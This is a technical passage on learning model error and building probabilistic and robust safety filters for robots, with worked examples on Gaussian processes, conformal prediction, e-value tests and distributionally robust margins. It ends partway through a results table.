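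Under the persistent model, if $\theta$ varies from one machine to another, 99.9 percent safety is an average over machines, and one machine in a thousand could fail on every run. Estimating the distribution of $\theta$ requires data from many machines, because even a very long recording from one machine contains only one draw of $\theta$.

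## Learning the model error from data

A designer can use recordings from a particular machine to estimate its friction and correct the nominal model. The filter then only has to guard against the remaining error.

### From recordings to a correction

The recordings are a list of states $x_k$ and commands $u_k$, sampled at regular intervals. The model error at each sample is the measured rate of change minus the predicted one:

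$$e_k=\dot x_k-f(x_k,u_k).$$

Few machines measure $\dot x_k$ directly. The obvious estimate divides the difference between successive states by the sampling interval, which magnifies sensor noise. Suppose the pendulum's speed sensor makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 rad/s, 50 times a second. The estimated acceleration then has an error with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt2\times 0.01}{0.02}\approx 0.7\ \text{rad/s}^2 .$$

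The pivot friction of 0.4 N·m changes the acceleration by only 0.2 rad/s², so a single estimate of the acceleration is nearly useless, and faster sampling makes the estimate worse. Taking differences over half a second reduces the error to about 0.03 rad/s², but also averages out any shorter effects, including the reversal of friction when the pendulum changes direction.

A common remedy is to fit a smooth curve to the states and differentiate it. Wabersich and colleagues tried this on data from a Segway robot. The derivative of the curve that fit the measured states most closely had nearly twice the accumulated error of the derivatives of two smoother curves. A designer may therefore have to accept a worse fit to the states to get a better estimate of their rate of change.

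The next step is to fit a function $f_\ell$ to the samples $e_k$ and add it to the nominal model:

$$\dot x=f(x,u)+f_\ell(x,u)+r(x,u),\qquad r=e-f_\ell .$$

The *residual* $r$ is the error that remains, though many papers use the word for the whole model error $e$. If the designer knows the form of the missing effect, $f_\ell$ has only a few unknown coefficients. For pivot friction, it could be $-c_1\,\mathrm{sgn}(\dot\theta)-c_2\dot\theta$, with $c_1$ and $c_2$ estimated by least squares. More flexible methods can also represent effects that nobody anticipated, but they usually need more data and computation.

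Some residual error always remains, because smoothing removes part of the signal and sampling misses fast motion. The filter therefore needs an assumption about the size of this error.

### Hand-tuned margins and hard bounds

Some designers use the corrected model without an error estimate. They multiply the limits on state and command by a factor below one, then test the machine and adjust the factor until the machine stays safe. On the pendulum, lowering the angle limit from 0.3 to 0.27 rad would achieve nothing, because the motor cannot hold the pendulum at rest beyond 0.151 rad. Planning with 87 percent of the torque would leave 2.6 N·m, which matches the allowance that the worst-case game required for 0.4 N·m of unknown torque.

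This approach often works. Wabersich and colleagues describe a Segway that exceeded its pitch and pitch-rate limits under a nominal filter but stayed within them when the filter included a learned correction. They also describe a miniature race car with a tyre model fitted by least squares. A person drove it safely for four seconds and then tried to leave the track, but a predictive filter kept the car on it. However, no theorem guarantees that a hand-tuned factor will work outside the tested conditions.

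A hard bound requires an assumption about smoothness. If the error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, an exact measurement at $x_i$ limits the error everywhere else:

$$|e(x)-e(x_i)|\le L\,\|x-x_i\| .$$

Suppose the pendulum's error depends only on its speed, with $L=2$ per second, and the designer has exact measurements of the error at intervals of 0.1 rad/s. Halfway between two adjacent measurements, the error is within 0.1 rad/s² of either measured value. A worst-case filter can use this bound directly.

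The weak point is $L$, because data cannot confirm an assumed value. Two samples that differ too much can refute it, but even if none do, the error might still change abruptly between samples. Real measurements are also noisy, and Wabersich and colleagues point out that this makes any guarantee about learning accuracy inherently probabilistic.

### Gaussian process regression

*Gaussian process regression* provides a correction and a probability distribution for the residual together. It treats the unknown error function as a random draw from a distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite list of states are jointly normal. Before any measurements, the mean is usually zero. A *kernel* gives the covariance between the values at two states, most often

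$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the typical size of the error, and the length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the error changes appreciably. Software usually sets both to the values that make the recorded data most probable.

Let $y$ be the list of measured errors, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let $K$ contain the covariances between the measured states, and $k_x$ those between a new state $x$ and the measured ones. Given the data, the error at $x$ is normal with mean and variance

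$$\mu(x)=k_x^{\mathsf T}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\mathsf T}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k_x .$$

The mean is the correction $f_\ell$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residual. With $\sigma_f=0.3$, $\sigma_n=0.1$ and a single measurement of −0.2 rad/s², the formulas give:

| Distance from the measured state | Mean (rad/s²) | Standard deviation (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
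| 0 | −0.18 | 0.09 |
| One length scale | −0.11 | 0.25 |
| Three length scales | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Close to the measurement, the correction nearly matches the measured value and the uncertainty is small. Far from it, the model returns to its initial assumptions, so a filter that uses the model becomes cautious in unfamiliar states.

If the error has $n$ components, a designer can give each one an interval

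$$\bigl[\mu_i(x)-\beta\sigma_i(x),\ \mu_i(x)+\beta\sigma_i(x)\bigr],\qquad \beta=\sqrt2\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}\bigl(p^{1/n}\bigr),$$

where erf is the error function of the normal distribution. At any one state, all $n$ intervals together then contain the true error with probability $p$. For $p=0.95$ and one component, $\beta$ is the familiar 1.96. With two independent components, each interval has to hold with probability $\sqrt{0.95}\approx0.975$, which raises $\beta$ to about 2.24.

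The method becomes slow with large data sets because the time to compute the variance at a new state grows with the square of the number of measurements. Approximations can reduce this time.

### From an interval to a safety guarantee

The intervals can serve as the disturbance set of a worst-case filter. Let $A$ be the event that they contain the true error at every state. The filter keeps the machine safe for every error inside the intervals, so

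$$\Pr(\text{safe})\ \ge\ \Pr(\text{safe}\mid A)\,\Pr(A)\ =\ 1\cdot\Pr(A).$$

If $A$ has probability at least $p$, the machine is safe for all time with probability at least $p$. The actual probability may be higher, because an error outside the intervals might push the machine away from danger.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats the error as a fixed but unknown function of the state, so nothing random happens while the machine runs. Here $p$ is the designer's confidence that the intervals contain this function, so $p=0.95$ means 95 percent confidence. If the intervals do contain it, every run is safe, but otherwise the machine may fail every time it reaches the same state. The risk does not accumulate over 3,000 control steps, as it did with independent noise, but a thousand identical machines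 with the same filter could all fail in that state.

The argument also needs intervals that hold at every state at once, which the multipliers 1.96 and 2.24 do not provide. If the errors at 20 widely separated states are independent, the probability that all 20 of their 95 percent intervals hold is $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$. Raising that probability to 95 percent requires a multiplier of about 3.0 for 20 states and about 3.5 for 100. In a Gaussian process, nearby values are correlated, so the length scale determines how many states are effectively independent.

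Fisac and colleagues reduce the problem by noting that the intervals only have to hold on one level set of the value function, which the machine would have to cross before leaving the safe set. But numerical methods could compute the joint probability for only about 25 points, so in their experiments they used a test at the current state alone, which gives a weaker guarantee.

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use a multiplier that does hold everywhere. After $N$ measurements it is

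$$\beta_N=\max_i\Bigl(B_i+\sigma_{n,i}\sqrt{2\bigl(\gamma_{i,N}+1+\log(n/\delta)\bigr)}\Bigr).$$

The constant $B_i$ bounds the norm of the error's $i$-th component in a function space that the kernel defines, which roughly limits how large and irregular that component can be. The term $\gamma_{i,N}$ measures the most that $N$ measurements could reveal about it, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the intervals fail to contain the error. This analysis treats the error as a fixed unknown function, so the probability comes only from measurement noise. The designer has to supply $B_i$, which is as hard to verify as the smoothness constant $L$.

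Capone and colleagues also address the case where the filter has no valid command because the learned model is still too uncertain. The machine then tries the command with the most favourable plausible effect on $h$, measures the result and updates the model. They prove that if measurements are frequent enough, the filter regains a valid command before the state reaches the boundary, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that at every state some command satisfies the true barrier condition by a fixed margin. This assumption may fail for a motor close to its torque limit.

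### Which friction can a machine learn?

Joint friction is a good candidate for learning because it changes little from day to day at a given speed. If it drifts slowly with temperature or wear, the designer can add time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that recent measurements count for more, as Fisac and colleagues suggest.

Dry friction is hard to learn because it jumps at zero speed, while the usual kernel assumes a smooth function and so smooths out the jump. For example, suppose a Gaussian process with this kernel, $\sigma_f=0.3$ rad/s² and a length scale of 0.1 rad/s, is fitted to two exact measurements of the pendulum's friction, −0.2 rad/s² at a speed of 0.05 rad/s and +0.2 rad/s² at −0.05 rad/s. At −0.01 rad/s it predicts 0.04 rad/s², with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.14 rad/s². The true value is 0.2 rad/s², well outside the interval.

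More measurements near zero speed would improve the prediction, but they would also narrow the interval. The formula for $\sigma$ uses only the locations of the measurements, not their values, so a surprising value does not widen the interval until the software refits the kernel. The guarantee of Capone and colleagues does not apply here, because a function with a jump has no finite $B_i$ for this kernel.

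The blurring affects slow returns towards upright. Friction makes the pendulum less safe only during returns, when friction pushes it outward. In the example, a worst-case filter would allow for an outward acceleration of 0.14 rad/s² instead of 0.2 rad/s² and apply about 0.11 N·m too little torque.

Fitting the coefficient of $\mathrm{sgn}(\dot\theta)$ preserves the jump, but the filter then needs a measurement of the pendulum's direction of motion. With the sensor noise assumed above, 31 percent of measurements at 0.005 rad/s give the wrong direction. At standstill, speed does not determine friction. A careful designer would use the learned value at higher speeds and keep the full allowance of ±0.4 N·m near zero speed.

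Other disturbances often have no underlying structure to learn from data, and Wabersich and colleagues give changing road friction and wind as examples. Data from a hundred kilometres of dry road can't be used to predict a patch of ice around the next bend. Unless the car can sense something that predicts grip, such as rain or temperature, recordings can only show how widely the friction coefficient varies. If the recorded values range from 0.4 to 0.9, a worst-case filter has to assume 0.4. At 20 m/s, it must then start braking 51 m from the wall, even on a dry road. The coefficient could also fall below the lowest recorded value.

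### A quadrotor that learns near the ground

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on quadcopters that learned to follow a height reference in a room 2.8 m high. The model contained only height, vertical speed and an unknown acceleration $d(x)$ that accounted for everything else. A reachability filter guarded against every value of $d$ within a given interval.

In the first flight, the learning controller started with all its parameters at zero, so the quadcopter fell. The filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 60 seconds, the controller roughly followed a reference that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. This flight used a fixed interval of ±1.5 m/s², so it tests the worst-case filter, not the learned model.

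In the second flight, a Gaussian process replaced the fixed interval. At first it had only 10 seconds of data, and its 95 percent intervals produced a safe set that was too large. The quadcopter soon measured disturbances close to the edge of these intervals. An additional check detected this, and the filter repeatedly steered the quadcopter away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the new safe set was larger than the original but smaller than the faulty one, and the check did not intervene again.

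The check starts with a 95 percent probability that $d(x)$ lies within the interval at the current state, and updates this probability with each new measurement. If it falls below a chosen threshold, the filter takes over, even if the quadcopter is well inside its computed safe set.

The third flight tested the check against a disturbance that was not in the model's data. A fan on the floor started to blow at the quadcopter after about 45 seconds. Without the check, the quadcopter hit the ground repeatedly, although its filter allowed for disturbances of ±2 m/s². With the check, it stayed away from the affected region for the rest of the flight.

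The result is encouraging, but the theory does not cover it, because the Gaussian process assumes that $d$ is a fixed function and the fan changed it in mid-flight. The check worked because the quadcopter encountered the airflow gradually as it descended. The check might not react in time to a sudden change, such as a car losing grip on ice.

Updating the safe set also takes time, about two seconds for this two-dimensional model. Wabersich and colleagues report that updates averaged 207 seconds in a later simulation of a quadcopter with ten state variables. During each update, a similar check had to keep the quadcopter out of the wind.

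### Neural networks that predict a distribution

Neural networks handle larger data sets than Gaussian processes, and some can predict a distribution of errors. Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues, in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, trained one to predict the mean and covariance of the model error in each state. Their filter uses both in the average-based barrier condition from the previous section. It ran 100 times a second on a quadcopter's small onboard computer during aggressive flight with a hanging load that the nominal model did not include. They report that it was less conservative than existing methods.

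Their simulation gives clearer numbers. A quadcopter dived towards the ground while the filter tried to keep it from hitting the floor, with random disturbances that grew stronger near the ground. The networks learned from 20 flights of two seconds each. Over 100 test flights per filter, the estimated probabilities of leaving the safe set were:

| Filter | Probability of leaving the safe set |
|---|---|
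| No correction | 56% |
| Learned mean only | 69% |
| Constant mean and covariance from the data | 0% |
| Learned mean and covariance | 11% |
| True mean and covariance | 32% |

The theoretical bound was 82 percent. The true mean error was zero, so the network that learned only the mean was fitting noise, and its correction made the results worse. The filter with constant values was the safest but also more conservative, because it allowed for strong disturbances even high above the ground. The learned filter was safer than the one with the true distribution, probably because the network overestimated the noise. With another data set, it might underestimate the noise instead.

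*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner et al., 2025) applies a similar network to a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The filter changes the walking speed and direction commands sent to the robot's existing controller, so the model error is the difference between the commanded and the actual motion of the body. The network uses the last four states and commands, which lets it account for delays. It needed about six minutes of walking data for each of two controllers.

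The robot had to walk past obstacles without touching them. With an ordinary filter, it either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, whereas the new filter got it past safely. The new filter also worked outdoors among pedestrians, with a person at the joystick. Yang and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, so these tests show that the method can work but not how reliable it is.

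The theoretical guarantee is also weak over long runs, because it limits the risk over only $K$ steps and the risks of successive periods add up. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, $K$ was 10 and each run lasted 2,000 steps, so a permitted risk of 1 percent per period would give a useless bound of 200 percent for the run. The simulated robot did much better than its target, but they measured the share of time steps in violation, whereas the target limits the risk over $K$ steps.

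### Keeping plans where the networks agree

None of these networks can reliably detect states unlike those in its training data. This is especially dangerous in a predictive filter, because the optimizer searches for any plan the model predicts is safe and can easily choose one that appears safe only because the model is wrong.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, address this with a method called UPSi. They train several networks on the same data, each of which predicts a mean and a noise variance for the next state. Disagreement between the means indicates a lack of data. For a single state variable with predicted noise variance $s^2$ and variance $v^2$ between the means, the measure of certainty is

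$$G=\frac{s^2}{s^2+v^2}.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the means have a standard deviation of 0.05, $G$ is 0.8. If the standard deviation of the means rises to 0.2, $G$ drops to 0.2. The filter accepts a plan only if it meets the usual constraints and $G$ stays above a threshold along the whole plan. The filter also surrounds the plan with a tube of ellipsoids to allow for the noise.

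The theorem that this tube contains every possible path assumes bounded noise, known smoothness constants and networks that are accurate wherever they agree. The last assumption is the most questionable because all the networks learn from the same data and may have similar errors. For example, several smooth networks could all blur the jump in dry friction in much the same way.

With the constants known, the tubes contained all 100,000 simulated paths of a cart that balances a pole. Frauenknecht and colleagues then tested a simplified filter on a simulated pendulum, the cart and a drone while each learned its task. It led to fewer failures than an earlier ensemble filter without the certainty constraint, particularly on the cart and the drone, and the machines learned equally well. But the simplified filter left out the allowance for linearization errors and the feedback that keeps the machine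 near its plan, and Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the formal guarantee. The optimization is also still too slow for real hardware.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces error intervals without a Gaussian process or any other assumption about the shape of the distribution. The designer sets aside $N$ recorded samples, computes the size of the prediction error in each, and sorts the results. The margin is the value at position

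$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted probability that the next error exceeds it. With 99 samples and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 95th smallest error. If the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is within the margin with probability at least 95 percent.

The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new samples is equally likely. A safety filter easily violates this condition, because a smaller margin lets a robot drive faster and closer to obstacles, where its prediction errors may be larger than in the recordings. A Gaussian process is less sensitive to such changes because the unknown function stays the same wherever the robot collects its data, but its weakness is that it relies on an assumed kernel.

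*Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts the margin while the machine runs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, use the standard rule

$$\alpha_{k+1}=\alpha_k+\eta(\alpha-e_k),$$

where $e_k$ is now 1 if the last error fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha_k$ and so widens the next interval. They add intervals that depend on the state and may extend further on one side than the other, because a uniform margin has to be wide enough for the worst states.

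Adding up the rule over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}e_k=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

As long as $\alpha_k$ stays bounded, the average miss rate approaches $\alpha$, whatever the source of the data. To keep $\alpha_k$ bounded, the interval has to become infinitely wide when $\alpha_k$ reaches zero, and no filter with a limited motor can act on such an interval. The result also holds only on average over time, so all the misses could occur on the icy parts of a road, where they matter most.

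### Testing a margin continuously

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) aim for a guarantee at every step. Their filter starts with a large margin that the designer knows is safe. At each step it measures the *barrier loss*, the amount by which $h$ falls short of the model's prediction, and tests whether a smaller margin $c$ would be enough.

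Each candidate margin has an evidence score $E$ that starts at 1. With $Z=1$ if the latest loss exceeded $c$ and $Z=0$ otherwise, the update is

$$E_{t+1}=E_t\,\bigl[1+\lambda(\alpha-Z_t)\bigr],$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. If the probability of exceeding $c$ is at least $\alpha$ at every step, the score cannot rise on average, so it is a supermartingale like those in the previous section. The probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. The filter can therefore check the score at every step and accept the margin as soon as the score reaches $1/\delta$, without increasing the risk of a false acceptance. Statisticians call such a score an *e-value*.

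With $\alpha=0.1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, every step without an excessive loss multiplies the score by 1.05, and every excessive loss multiplies it by 0.55. The score reaches the threshold of 20 after 62 steps in a row without an excessive loss. Each excessive loss requires about 12 more such steps.

The test remains valid even though the filter influences its own data, because it is based on the probability of an excessive loss given everything that has happened so far, including the latest command. The losses therefore need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution.

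However, a successful test shows only that the risk was below $\alpha$ at some point during the test. To use the margin later, Trakas and colleagues assume that the risk has since grown by at most a known amount, which depends on the changes in state, command and disturbance. The filter uses the margin only if the resulting risk is still below a second limit $\alpha_0$, and it regularly starts new tests.

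They simulated a robot in a maze with $\alpha_0=0.3$ and compared the method with two adaptive conformal methods:

| Method | Average margin, as a share of the safe margin | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% at some step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe margin throughout | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 65.5% |
| E-values, simple limit on risk growth | 97% | 0% |
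| E-values, detailed limit on risk growth | 52% | 0% |

The conformal methods were designed only for an average of 30 percent, so it is not surprising that they sometimes exceeded it. The e-value method stayed within the limit, but it saved almost no time with a simple bound on risk growth. With a detailed bound based on the maze's geometry, the robot finished in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4.

The guarantee again applies to single steps. If the risk of breaking the barrier condition is 30 percent per step, the risk of breaking it at least once in ten steps can reach 97 percent. The robot can break the condition without leaving the safe set, but the paper's bound for a whole run becomes useless just as quickly.

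The method is best suited to friction that changes slowly, as in a joint. There, the risk can grow only a little between a test and the use of its result, so the filter can keep using a smaller margin for a long time. On a road where ice may appear without warning, a valid limit on risk growth would be so large that the filter could never switch from its safe margin to a smaller one.

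## Models that combine sets and probabilities

A designer can use a bounded set for some unknowns and a probability distribution for others. The guarantees based on sets and those based on distributions are closely related, and in one special case they are the same.

### When zero risk means worst-case safety

Hsu and colleagues state that the robust condition is equivalent to a chance constraint with $\varepsilon=0$. This is true only under certain conditions. One is that the distribution's *support*, the smallest closed set that contains the disturbance with probability one, is the whole set $D$.

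If the machine is safe for every sequence in $D$, and every draw lies in $D$ with probability one, the probability of failure is zero. Conversely, suppose that some sequence in $D$ leads to failure. If small changes in the sequence always cause only small changes in the motion, and the failure states form an open set (such as $p<0$ for the vehicle near a wall), all sufficiently similar sequences also lead to failure. Independent draws produce one of these sequences with positive probability, so the probability of failure is not zero.

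Without those conditions, the equivalence can fail. For example, if $d$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the machine fails only when $d$ is exactly 0.5, the probability of failure is zero but the robust condition does not hold. This exception matters little in practice, because no real failure depends on an infinitely precise value.

Whether successive disturbances are independent matters more. Suppose $D=[-1,1]$ and the machine fails if two successive disturbances differ by more than 1. If the disturbance is drawn at random once and stays fixed for the whole run, as a friction coefficient might, the machine never fails. It still does not satisfy the robust condition, which covers every sequence of values in $D$, including a jump from −1 to 1.

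For any positive $\varepsilon$, the chance constraint is weaker than the robust condition. If $d$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the machine fails when $d>1-\varepsilon$, it meets the chance constraint exactly but violates the robust condition. The two margins can differ widely even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. If the error is the sum of 100 independent errors, each uniform between −1 and 1, the robust condition needs a margin of 100, while a chance constraint with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ needs only about 27.

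### Why one machine may need both

A speed sensor's noise is easy to describe with a distribution because an engineer can record thousands of readings in a few minutes. The machine's friction coefficient may be a fixed value that nobody has measured, and the designer may know only a range from the bearing's data sheet. Putting a distribution on that range would assume information the designer does not have.

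Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, make this argument with a drone. Weather data can supply a distribution for the wind, but the drone's mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. With $\theta$ for the unknown parameter and $\Theta$ for its range, the corresponding safety guarantee is

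$$\inf_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \Pr\nolimits_\theta\bigl(x_k\in X\ \text{for } k=0,\dots,H\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

This is the worst case over the set of a probability. Unlike a distribution over $\theta$, it protects each individual machine.

One method divides the state space into small regions and estimates the probability of moving from one to another. For each of 20,000 noise samples, it computes the set of all next states possible given the unknown mass. The share of samples for which this set lies entirely inside a region gives a lower bound on the transition probability, and the share for which the set touches the region gives an upper bound. Both bounds include an allowance for the finite number of samples. The method then finds the controller with the highest worst-case probability of reaching a goal safely.

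In the drone simulation, Badings and colleagues made the wind almost negligible to isolate the effect of the mass. A controller designed for exactly 1 kg fell short of its guaranteed success probability from 6 percent of starting states when the true mass was at either end of the range. The combined method met its guarantee from every starting state, even for masses well outside the range, which suggests that it is conservative. In a second test, Badings and colleagues added a coefficient that they sometimes call friction, but it multiplies position and so acts as a spring.

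The region method needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows. For a building with five rooms, the full model had ten state variables, which was too many for the method. Badings and colleagues therefore treated each room separately and represented the heat from its neighbours as a bounded disturbance.

### What the disturbance can react to

A worst-case probability also depends on the order of events. Suppose the noise $w$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, an opponent chooses $d$ from the same two values, and the machine fails if they match. An opponent who chooses first succeeds half the time. One who sees $w$ first always succeeds. In general,

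$$\Pr(\text{safe for every } d)\ \le\ \inf_{d\in D}\Pr(\text{safe under } d),$$

and the gap can be as large as in this example.

Friction can reasonably be modelled as an opponent whose choices depend on the present state but not on future noise. The friction force depends on the direction of motion, which past noise has influenced, but it cannot depend on a gust that has not happened yet. If the opponent's choices could also depend on future noise, the guarantee would still be valid, but the filter would be more cautious than necessary.

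Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, study such systems in the form

$$x_{k+1}\in G(x_k,v_k).$$

Here $v_k$ is independent random noise, and $G$ gives a set of possible next states from which an opponent chooses after the noise is drawn. One of their examples is a water tank with random monthly rainfall and a demand known only to lie between $a$ and $b$. The designer bounds the probability that the tank runs dry by assuming a demand of $b$ every month, and the probability that it overflows by assuming a demand of $a$.

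Their barrier function $B$ is non-negative, at most $\delta$ at the start and greater than $\Delta$ in every unsafe state. In every other state it must satisfy

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sup_{x^+\in G(x,v)}B(x^+)\Bigr]\ \le\ B(x).$$

This is the condition behind the martingale bound, but with the opponent's best move inside the average. If the opponent knows the noise only up to the present step, the same argument shows that the probability that the machine ever becomes unsafe is at most $\delta/\Delta$.

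The paper's formulas give the opponent more power, because they let each choice depend on the entire noise sequence, including future values. The condition above is then no longer enough. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan prove the same bound under two further assumptions: $B$ is concave, and $G$ is convex, meaning that a mixture of two possible transitions is itself a possible transition. The designer can then replace the noise by its mean and check only

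$$\sup_{x^+\in G(x,\mathbb E[v])}B(x^+)\ \le\ B(x).$$

This is much easier to compute, but the assumptions are restrictive. A non-negative concave function on the whole real line is constant, so the method needs a limited state space, such as water levels above zero. The bounds can also be very loose. In one example, the state rises by at most $v$ per step, with $v$ uniform between 0 and 0.2, and becomes unsafe above 20. For a risk below 25 percent over four steps, the concave method requires a start at or below 4.6, although any start below 19.2 is certain to be safe because four steps can add at most 0.8.

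Another of their examples shows what happens when convexity fails. A quantity starts at 0.3, is unsafe at 1.2 and changes by $2\gamma v$ per step, where $v$ is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2 and the opponent picks $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The paper bounds the probability of becoming unsafe at 25 percent. This bound is correct if the opponent picks $\gamma$ before $v$ is drawn and the quantity stays positive, as the paper assumes, because the quantity's average then cannot rise. But an opponent who sees $v$ first can pick $\gamma = 1$ when $v$ is positive and $\gamma = 0$ when $v$ is negative. The quantity then rises by 0.1 per step on average and almost certainly becomes unsafe within the 30 simulated steps. Only 12 of the paper's 200 simulated runs became unsafe, so the simulation cannot have used this strategy.

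### Adding the two margins

Designers can often handle bounded uncertainty and random noise separately. In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025) first compute a radius $r_t$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the state stays within $r_t$ of its noise-free path throughout the run. They then shrink the constraint set by $r_t$ and check that the noise-free path stays inside the smaller set for every bounded disturbance. This second step is a worst-case problem, so the methods for bounded sets apply. *Stochastic MPC with robustness to bounded parametric uncertainty* (2022) uses a similar split for predictive control, with tubes for the unknown parameters and probabilistic sets for the noise.

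The radius grows only with $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. Reducing the permitted risk from 1 percent to one in a million increases it by a factor of at most 1.7, whereas a radius based on Markov's inequality would grow a hundredfold. In a simulated chain of three masses, a predictive controller with the older radius had no solution for risks below 4 percent. With the new radius, the controller worked at 0.2 percent, and all 3,000 simulated runs were safe.

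An example shows how the models differ. A robot drives 100 steps without correcting its course and then passes a post on one side. Each step adds a sideways error of $b+w_k$. The bias $b$ is constant and lies between −0.2 and 0.2 cm, and the noise $w_k$ is independent across steps and normal with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The probability that the robot hits the post must be at most 0.1 percent.

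The noise adds up to a normal error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the bias adds up to at most 20 cm. The combined model therefore needs a margin of

$$20+3.09\times10\approx 51\ \text{cm},$$

where 3.09 standard deviations correspond to a one-sided risk of 0.1 percent. A model with only a set has to cut off the normal distribution somewhere, for example at 3 cm per step, and then assume that every error reaches its limit in the same direction. A model with only a distribution might treat the bias as uniformly distributed over its range, either with a new draw at each step or with one draw for the whole run.

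| Model | Margin | Risk if $b=0$ | Risk if $b=0.2$ cm towards the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set only | 320 cm | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Distribution only, new bias each step | 31 cm | 0.09% | 13% |
| Distribution only, one bias per run | 43 cm | 0.001% | 1.2% |
| Combined | 51 cm | below 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The distribution with one bias per run meets the 0.1 percent limit on average over robots, but the robot with the largest bias exceeds the limit by a factor of twelve. The combined model protects that robot by adding 8 cm to the margin. The set-only margin is more than six times as large as the combined one. The set-only model also assumes that noise never exceeds 3 cm, but at least one noise value does in about a quarter of runs. This causes no harm here because the other errors do not all reach their bounds.

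### Sets of distributions

The combined model still assumes that the noise distribution is exactly right. *Distributionally robust* methods replace that single distribution with an *ambiguity set*, a collection of distributions that might be the true one, and require the chance constraint to hold for all of them.

One such collection contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. The Cantelli condition from *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* is already distributionally robust over this collection. *Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints* (2024) uses the mean and covariance to turn a chance constraint into a worst-case problem, in which the constraint must hold for every disturbance in an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid grows as the permitted risk shrinks. For a single disturbance and a risk of 1 percent, it reaches 10 standard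 deviations from the mean.

Another collection contains all distributions within a distance $\beta$ of an estimated one. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Under its strictest version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, no part of the probability may move further than $\beta$. Each possible noise sequence may then shift by up to $\beta$, which is equivalent to adding a bounded disturbance chosen by an opponent who sees all the noise in advance.

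Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, derive the resulting margin. Let $H(w)$ be the smallest distance from failure during a run with noise sequence $w$, and let $L$ be the most that $H$ can change per unit of change in $w$. If a run fails under some distribution in the set, the corresponding run under the estimated distribution $\hat P$ comes within $L\beta$ of failure. Therefore

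$$\sup_{Q}\ \Pr\nolimits_Q\bigl(H(w)<0\bigr)\ \le\ \Pr\nolimits_{\hat P}\bigl(H(w)\le L\beta\bigr),$$

where $Q$ ranges over the ambiguity set. The filter needs samples only from $\hat P$, and it counts every near miss within $L\beta$ as a failure.

For the robot and the post, a constant bias of 0.2 cm in each of the 100 errors shifts the sequence by a Euclidean distance of $\beta=0.2\sqrt{100}=2$ cm. Each centimetre of this distance can change the final position by up to $L=10$ cm, so the allowance is $L\beta=20$ cm, the same as in the combined model. A designer who overlooked the accumulation and set $\beta$ to 0.2 cm would add only 2 cm, and the robot with the largest bias would hit the post in about 10 percent of runs.

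### The DRS-gatekeeper filter

Cherenson and colleagues build this margin into gatekeeper, the filter that follows the controller for as long as a simulated escape remains valid. Their version, DRS-gatekeeper, simulates many noisy runs for each candidate switching time, counts the near misses, and computes an upper confidence limit on the failure probability. The filter then adopts the plan with the latest switching time that has an acceptable limit. If there is none, it keeps its previous plan.

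A candidate may have at most about 33 near misses in 1,000 runs when 50 candidates are tested at 90 percent confidence with a permitted risk of 10 percent. Half of that risk is reserved for the time after the escape.

The first test was a simulated vehicle that had to pass two obstacles and could not stop. The filters used a noise distribution shifted by up to 0.1 from the true one. Over 25 starting points, the results were:

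| Filter | Safe runs | Mean time to goal | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust CBF | 16% | 6.2 s | 0.026 s |
| Wasserstein predictive control | 28% | 5.1 s | 7.3 s |
| Statistical model predictive shielding | 4% | 9.6 s | 0.010 s |
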